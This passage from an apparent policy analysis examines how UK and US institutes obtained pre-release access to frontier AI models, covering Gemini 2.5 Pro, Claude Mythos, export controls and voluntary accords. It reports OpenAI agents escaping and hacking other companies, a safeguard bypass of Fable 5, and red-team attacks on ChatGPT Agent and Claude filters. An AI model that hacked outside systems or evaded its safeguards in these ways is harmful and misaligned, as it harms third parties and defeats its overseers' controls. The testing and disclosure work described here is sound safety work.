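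The burden Clark described might ease once the two sides worked out a routine. Clegg's objection was harder to answer, because each additional government that wants access to a model adds to the delay and the risk of a leak. The Bletchley text assigned the main role to governments in the countries where developers build their models, which partly supported Clegg's position.

A contributor to an online forum on AI safety wrote that people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately called the report very wrong, and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. These insiders apparently could not say more because information about such models was secret. This account is second-hand and anonymous, and it does not account for what Clark and Clegg said on the record. In May the institute stated that it had tested "a frontier model" before its deployment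 and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. That statement is consistent with both the report and the insiders' objection, because it mentions testing only one model.

Anthropic's position changed within about two months. When it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that it had given UK AISI the model to test before release. That August, Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) reported that Anthropic "already shares some of its models" with the British institute.

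The timing is consistent with the bad press of April having worked, but also with Anthropic having simply finished the arrangements that Clark had mentioned before the article appeared. Anthropic markets itself as the safety-minded company, so a story like Politico's could damage it more than most companies. Its leaders had also argued for government testing from the beginning. The article may have brought the first British test forward, but Anthropic was probably already willing to have one.

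### A law that kept receding

The prospect of legislation grew that summer and then faded. Labour won the general election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and put UK AISI at arm's length from ministers.

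The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and in June that they had put it off for at least another year in favour of a broader one. A company deciding in March 2025 whether to give the British government access to a new model had less reason to fear a British law than it did a few months earlier.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

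That month Google released a model that many considered the best available, without publishing anything about safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) covers the first two weeks of the dispute. A timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, continues into June.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did or said | Pressure at the time |
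|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone as an "experimental" model, with no model card | None |
| 2–3 April | Told Fortune that a safety report was "forthcoming", and TechCrunch that it had published no card because the release was experimental | Questions from journalists |
| By 9 April | Did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model | Fortune accused it of apparently breaking its promises |
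| 16 April | Published a short model card that did not mention outside testing | Continuing press criticism |
| 28 April | Added a mention of outside testers without naming them | One governance expert had called the card "meager" |
| Late June | Published a longer report that still did not name the testers or say whether governments were involved | Little new |
| 29 August | Named three private testers and said when UK AISI had received the model | An open letter from 60 parliamentarians |

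Google published the card a week after Fortune's story, and the mention of outside testers followed 12 days later. Google had already said that a card was coming, so the April articles can be credited at most with getting it published sooner or making it slightly more detailed. The question about government testers went unanswered.

PauseAI volunteers then emailed their own representatives, asking them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories included members of the Commons and the Lords, two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to state for each release which government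 bodies and private firms had tested the model and when.

The letter relied on the Seoul promise of May 2024 rather than the vaguer Bletchley text. The Seoul promise was to explain any part that governments play in assessing models. PauseAI argued that Google had explicitly broken it by staying silent even when reporters asked. Google could reply that the promise set no deadline, which may be why the letter demanded one. But the company took almost five months to answer a direct question, and its answer contained nothing that looks too sensitive to publish.

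*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company said it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The statement did not say when UK AISI received the model, but Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared it only after the release on 25 March. The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

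Sharing the model late did not clearly break a written promise to Britain. The Seoul wording left that choice to Google, and Google's home government is the American one. Google might also argue that the final version in June was the real release, and that UK AISI could have examined the model before then. The letter's point about deployment mattered because a promise to test before deployment delays nothing if a company can release a model to the whole public and call it an experiment. Hersey reported a month later that civil society groups were worried about this way of releasing models.

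#### Whether the letter changed anything

The letter almost certainly got Google to disclose when UK AISI had received the model. Google had ignored the question in April but answered it when TIME was preparing a story about the letter. Nothing else seems to have happened that week that would explain the answer.

The letter's effect on later access is much less certain. Google said when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 that it had given early access to bodies such as UK AISI, and it again named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. This met much of the letter's third demand, although Google gave no testing dates. But Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had also provided earlier generations of Gemini to the institute, so Gemini 3 may have been a return to its usual practice after one lapse. European duties for makers of powerful models had also begun to apply that August, which gave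 Google another reason to arrange outside testing.

Naming government testers did not become routine. Google named none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, although Sandle's report suggests that UK AISI was still receiving Google's models before release. Google may therefore have provided the access that the transparency campaign's signatories wanted without making the public statement they had asked for.

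### When Washington wanted the models first

Companies still gave UK AISI access to models while the AI bill was on hold. It evaluated a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release around the start of September. If companies had cooperated mainly because they feared a British law, they should have become less willing as the bill was delayed. Google's lapse in March 2025 fits that prediction, but the later tests do not. Any of the other three motives could explain those tests.

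Anthropic then withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before launch. ITPro reported that the model launched on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, in a version with relaxed safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that this was the first time a major model had been kept from UK AISI before launch. But by Google's own account, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an earlier case. Comparable American organisations got access to Mythos 5.1, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift.

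Outsiders criticised the decision at once. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent", and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". The British government had the most to complain about but avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. When a government withholds criticism in this way, refusing does less damage to a company's reputation.

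The explanation came about two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of making sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access to Mythos 5.1.

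Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's story. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get these models either. An American official described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model". That statement is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless the policy was new or OpenAI had not yet been asked to follow it.

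This changes how much can be learned about reputation from the Mythos 5.1 case. Anthropic had to choose between a British request and an American one, a few months after Washington had used export controls to cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. In the formula for the company's decision, the American request greatly increased *C*, the cost of granting access, and a few weeks of bad headlines in London could hardly outweigh that increase.

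The White House reversed its position in October. American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on a Telegraph story. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the Telegraph's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes before the change.

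If that account is right, private diplomatic pressure on the US government restored access. Publicity may have helped by making the restriction awkward for Washington, but the Trump administration was also becoming less hostile to safety measures in general. On 9 October its AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. The reversal allowed companies to share again but did not oblige them to, so they could go back to deciding case by case.

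### Calls for a legal power

By then, British legislators had begun to ask for more than voluntary commitments. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the escape of OpenAI's agents that July. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering new legal requirements.

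Onwurah also raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Such close ties between officials and companies make informal requests easier, but officials may also be less willing to embarrass a company that refuses.

Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new AI bill and a single regulator with the power to enforce it. Two of the committee's members, Shami Chakrabarti and Desmond Swayne, had signed the letter to Hassabis a year earlier. The committee focused mainly on issues such as discrimination, privacy and legal remedies, so its bill would not necessarily give UK AISI access to frontier models. Its full report, *Human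 Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), does examine testing by regulators before a product reaches the market.

On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the questions covered how the companies work with UK AISI. A hearing is stronger public scrutiny than an open letter because the company has to send someone to answer in person and the committee can ask again.

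Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including "Lack of statutory powers for model access", no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee's members came from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, which makes its conclusions harder for companies to dismiss as one party's project.

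The government has not gone that far. In October Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches, but they would apply to operators of critical infrastructure and would not give testers access to unreleased models. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Downing Street, 2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that includes independent checks on AI systems.

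Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A company deciding how to respond to UK AISI can therefore expect at least one international negotiation before any British law of the kind Sunak first hinted at in 2023.

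## The United States: from voluntary agreements to pressure backed by threats

British ministers could only ask for models, while American officials have at times been able to do more. From January 2024 the Commerce Department could make companies report the results of their safety tests, and in June 2026 it used export controls to take two models off the market within a day. For much of the time in between, American officials threatened AI companies with very little. Comparing the companies' behavior in these periods helps to separate the effect of reputation from that of threats.

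### A reporting duty and two agreements

The Biden administration based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to share the results of their own safety tests, but they did not have to let officials test the models. The duty therefore covered some of the internal information on the fifth rung of the ladder, but not access for testers before release. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) notes that President Trump rescinded the order that created the duty within hours of returning to office in January 2025.

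In August 2024, while the duty was in force, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that it did not require, letting the US AI Safety Institute evaluate their models before and after release. They had some reason to fear regulation, because California's legislature passed SB 1047 that month. The bill would have placed safety duties on large developers, but the governor vetoed it in September. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI had the same reason and announced no such agreement, so the threat does not explain why only two companies signed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both presented themselves as unusually careful about safety, which gave them more to lose by refusing. Anthropic's leaders had also argued for government testing all along, so conviction may explain its signature just as well as reputation does.

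### Testing without much of a threat

Trump's return removed most of the federal threat. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the renamed institute, CAISI, a mission centred on national security and American competitiveness. The two companies stayed in the arrangement. CAISI renegotiated their agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

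If companies had admitted testers only to avoid federal regulation, they should have lost interest in 2025. They stayed, which is the best American evidence that they had another reason to cooperate. That reason may not have been reputation. CAISI had become the industry's main government contact for testing, and companies hoping to sell to federal agencies would want to stay on good terms with it. California and the European Union were also still making rules. And NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place after January 2025 or whose models they covered, so companies may have given less access than before.

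On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, which let CAISI test their models before release and in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and that spring the administration considered requiring companies to share models before release. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

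xAI is the most telling of the three. Critics had complained about its safety record for a long time without getting the government access to its models. It then signed within about a month of the Mythos announcement. The negotiations may have started earlier, and xAI had its own reasons to please the administration, but criticism alone had clearly not been enough.

### The June order and the power of the customer

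Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process that deals only with models' hacking ability. Officials develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when the first outside customers get the model, which may be well before the public does. Developers can also work with officials to choose those partners.

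The order describes all this as voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before its start, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Twelve days later Trump signed the version that allowed 30 days of access.

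OpenAI promised within days to give the government early access, and Anthropic praised the order. Tillipman suggests three reasons for companies to welcome an order that cannot compel them: they would help write the terms, a working voluntary system is the best argument against a compulsory one, and the leading developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell it more.

An agency that buys AI could make participation in the testing framework a minimum condition for bidders, or give participants a better score. Tillipman thinks the second method is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a rule. Contractors can also pass the government's demands on to their own suppliers, so a developer might have to meet them without signing a federal contract. One precedent is a federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services,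 which began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later became law.

Tillipman does not name an agency that has already scored a bidder on whether it admitted the testers, so this is a forecast. But AI companies had just seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government order agencies to stop using its technology, after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models. Even without a new statute, companies could see that a refusal might lose them federal business. In the formula for the company's decision, that possible loss is a further cost of refusing.

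### Export controls on Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could go much further. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describe most of what followed.

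| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, early in the day | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, without success |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign staff |
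| 12 June, by about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable, because Anthropic cannot check nationality and has to shut everyone out |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again |

The two sides disagree about why persuasion failed. Sacks claimed that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. It also said the technique got Fable to do only routine defensive work, and that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese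 access* gives a different motive, the fear that a Chinese organisation had obtained Mythos. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so outsiders could not check which explanation was right.

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had let American officials, UK AISI and private firms spend thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. The government still punished the company for keeping a product on sale. Other companies might reasonably conclude that admitting testers would not protect them from a sudden order, although few would conclude that keeping testers out was safer.

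Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the product, without success, then got everything they had asked for the same day by issuing an order with legal force. However, Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people, and withdrawing it would cost vastly more than a few days of testing. The failure of these requests therefore does not mean that officials cannot persuade a company to accept a test.

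The government did get more testing out of the dispute. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised early access to important new models and their safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the government's evaluators. It also promised to report serious weaknesses quickly, provide computing power for government tests and research, and help develop a shared industry standard. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic's promises extend from the third rung of the ladder to the sixth, and are far more specific than anything companies signed at the White House in 2023 or in Seoul.

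The export controls were only part of the reason for Anthropic's promises. Anthropic said the list combined new proposals with work it had done with American testers for nearly two years, and it had already called for a law giving the government power to block unsafe releases. It also had money at stake beyond lost sales of Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models at will. Still, Anthropic made these promises at the end of an 18-day standoff, and the threat very probably explains their timing and much of their detail.

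### OpenAI accepts a limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it launched the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The wider launch did not happen until July.

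Reputation explains very little of this decision. The public had no reason to think badly of OpenAI for launching on schedule, and the delay disappointed customers. OpenAI may have shared the government's security concerns, but its complaints suggest it would have launched more widely if officials had not objected. It also knew what had happened to Anthropic, which could have affected its choice even if no official made an explicit threat.

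### The dispute over licensing

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, though no single step created such a system. His main evidence is the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's limited launch and a report on 8 July that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light".

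The criticism comes from a think tank on the right as well as from Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime in June. A senior official's wording also supports the criticism. When the controls on Fable ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, CyberScoop reported.

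The government says it has no licensing system and does not want one. Section 3(c) of the June order rules out interpreting the order as authority to create one, and senior officials told Politico that export controls had been a last resort. CSIS also considered the order light-touch, but it was describing the text, not the export controls that followed.

Both sides are partly right. A licensing system normally has published conditions that apply to everyone, and a company that meets them can insist on its licence. AI developers have no such conditions or entitlement. Conner's examples also concern only two companies over about four weeks, and no known rule requires other developers to wait for approval. But a company whose income depends on its next model would be reckless to rely on the disclaimer and launch over an official objection. An official also described September's request to keep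 new models from UK AISI as policy for "every new frontier model". For the leading companies, then, the system probably works much like licensing, but without the usual protections.

Conner would let the government restrict a dangerous model and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to a power that nobody outside the executive can check. Conner imagines a president who quietly holds back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner proposes a law that would allow temporary restrictions but require officials to disclose them and let companies challenge them in court.

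#### What secrecy does to reputation

In October, months after the framework was complete, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). In June, CAISI had also stopped reporting publicly on its evaluations because administration officials told it to.

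Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large omission because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a system that depends on developers' cooperation has little influence over companies in a rival country. Those companies are unlikely to care much about the prospect of federal contracts or bad press in Washington.

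Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Tillipman accepts this but argues that the standard itself should be public. Because the administration kept the whole framework secret, the public also cannot see which companies have joined, or which models officials requested and which they received. Journalists and campaigners therefore cannot criticise a refusal, which weakens public pressure and makes cooperation depend even more on fear of the government.

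### The legal limits on official pressure

American law allows officials to persuade but restricts some kinds of threat, a distinction the Supreme Court explained in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. An official may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it, but may not threaten a company with government action to punish or suppress someone's views.

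To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences. A testing body that asks for a model, or announces that a company refused, is almost certainly using persuasion, because it has no power to punish anyone and can describe the refusal without mentioning consequences.

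Even a real threat over testing might not violate the First Amendment. An official who threatens a company for refusing a test usually wants to learn what the model can do, not to silence anyone. To win on First Amendment grounds, the company would have to show that the safety concern was a pretext for punishing its opinions. Otherwise it would need a different argument, such as that Congress never gave officials the power they were threatening to use.

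Anthropic has won on the first kind of argument in its dispute with the Pentagon, which is not about testing. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one of the government's designations of the company as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. A month later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

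These rulings give AI companies limited protection when they refuse a test. The California decision protects a company from punishment for what it says, but a company can refuse a test without saying anything. Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited about six months for the August ruling, whereas the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A company that loses sales every day its model is unavailable will usually settle long before a judge decides whether the officials had the right to act. The June order also makes a challenge harder, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Tillipman adds that a bidder might be able to contest the terms of a contract but not the classified benchmark behind them.

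### Rogue agents and the September accord

Public alarm grew over the summer for a different reason, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked other companies. OpenAI then reported more cases of agents misbehaving and had published 19 by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. The company was also facing a class-action lawsuit over the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

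That same day, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord calling for "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies are to put technical controls on their models, give internal staff the authority to monitor them, bring in an outside evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

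The incidents put almost every kind of pressure on the companies at once. They damaged OpenAI's reputation, led to a lawsuit and gave legislators a reason to act. But the threat of a new federal law was weak. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and the president still opposed legislation. Members had introduced bills on frontier models, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". The accord does mention future "laws or regulations". Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

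The companies may have offered just enough to make a campaign for a law seem less urgent, as in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model of self-regulation. They may also have wanted to please a president whose administration had switched off a competitor's models that June. They faced a weak threat from Congress, a stronger one from the executive and a summer of bad publicity, and nobody can say which of these led them to sign.

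In December the companies added dates to their promises. Semafor's Ashley Gold reported the dates on 3 December, before the White House published them that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to have set up an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. These promises are still voluntary, but they are much easier to check than the "as appropriate" clauses agreed at Seoul, since a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise to hire one just by signing a contract.

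Each company will also hire its own auditor, a private firm rather than a government tester. The published deadlines include no requirement that the auditor examine a model before release or send its findings to the government. The firm may lack the classified information that CAISI can use, and it may hope to be hired again. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies known to have testing agreements with CAISI in May, and they can meet the December deadlines without making one.

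## What the testing bodies were allowed to see and publish

A company that lets a government test its model still chooses which version the testers get, how long they have it and which internal documents they see. When the company announces that a government tested the model, it often leaves these details out.

UK AISI evaluated more than 30 leading models between November 2023 and December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of these models were already public, and the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has not published a count of refusals. No title or summary on its blog between February 2024 and October 2026 mentions a company refusing testing. The public learned from journalists that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release and that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1.

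### Six documented tests

A few tests are documented well enough to place on the ladder of cooperation. The testers described their work on OpenAI's o1 model in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and in a longer technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). UK AISI also described two of its own exercises in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Most of the detail about the 2025 work comes from the companies, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

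In the last column, 2 means ordinary access after release, 3 access before release, 4 access to versions with safeguards removed, 5 access to internal safety information, and 6 acting on the findings.

| Model and testers | Timing and length | What the company supplied | What became public | Changes reported | Rungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several public models, UK AISI, April 2024 | After release; length not stated | Nothing beyond ordinary access mentioned | Headline results in May 2024 | None | 2 |
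| OpenAI o1, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Before release; "a limited period" | An early version without all the planned safeguards | Joint report 13 days after release, minus UK AISI's biology findings | None | 3, partly 4 |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI, July 2025 | Early access, then attacks on the released product; length not stated | The product, early enough to study its design | OpenAI's account, September 2025 | Two flaws fixed within one business day | 2, 3 and 6 |
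| Safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, UK AISI, 2025 | Before and after release; May to August | Unreleased safeguards, versions with guardrails removed, internal policies, the safety monitors' reasoning | OpenAI's account, September 2025 | Product repairs, better enforcement, retrained filters | 3 to 6 |
| Safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, UK AISI and CAISI, 2025 | Before and after release, within a collaboration of about a year | Versions from unprotected to fully protected, safeguard designs, known weaknesses, live filter scores | Anthropic's account, September 2025 | Repairs and a redesign of the safeguards | 3 to 6 |
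| Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI, April 2026 | Before any general release; length not stated | Not stated | Hacking results six days after the announcement | None | 3 |

The companies reported changes after testers attacked their safeguards and products, but not after testers measured what o1 and Mythos could do. A company can often repair a weak safeguard in days, and the repair improves the product for customers. A dangerous ability is much harder to remove, so acting on it may mean delaying the model or restricting who gets it. Anthropic did restrict Mythos, but it had decided to do so by the time it announced the model.

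### Repairs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for a customer. CAISI's team had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

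The testers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the clearest case of a government test making a product safer, but CAISI apparently found the flaws only after customers had begun using the product.

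From May 2025, UK AISI looked for ways to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse across a range of questions rather than one at a time. OpenAI built special configurations for the testers and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and whenever OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, the testers attacked it again.

UK AISI's testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to some, OpenAI fixed the product; for others, it corrected how it enforced its policies or retrained its filters. It does not say that it fixed everything. By the end, developing an attack that got past all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger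 than before.

Anthropic gave both testing bodies similar access and kept in touch with them daily at critical times. The testers found several kinds of weakness in the filters that guard its Claude models. One successful attack led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

These accounts come from the companies the governments tested. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had in-depth access but referred readers to the companies' own posts for the findings. NIST did the same two weeks later. Neither company mentions anything the testers asked for and did not get, so the public record can't show where the access stopped. The access did have limits, since UK AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained.

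### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

UK AISI gave Mythos hacking exercises in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

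The AI Security Institute also described the limits of these results. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test could not show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation focused on industrial systems. A newer version later cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic had therefore continued to give the institute access.

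UK AISI did not say when it received Mythos. Even its quickest tests, including checking and reporting, take longer than six days, so it very probably had the model before the announcement.

A company would normally not welcome a finding that its model is good at hacking, but Anthropic had already made that claim about its own model. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, described the British report as an independent analysis that backed up Anthropic's claims. The report therefore supported both a safety warning and a selling point. Anthropic had little reason to fear the British test, so its willingness to allow it is weak evidence of how a company would treat testers who were likely to contradict it.

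### What companies gain from being tested

The record from 2025 supports the commercial explanation for cooperation more than it supports the explanation that companies fear bad publicity. To test o1, the American institute brought in specialists from the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, a team that a company could not easily hire. OpenAI writes that working with governments lets it "tap into their national security expertise".

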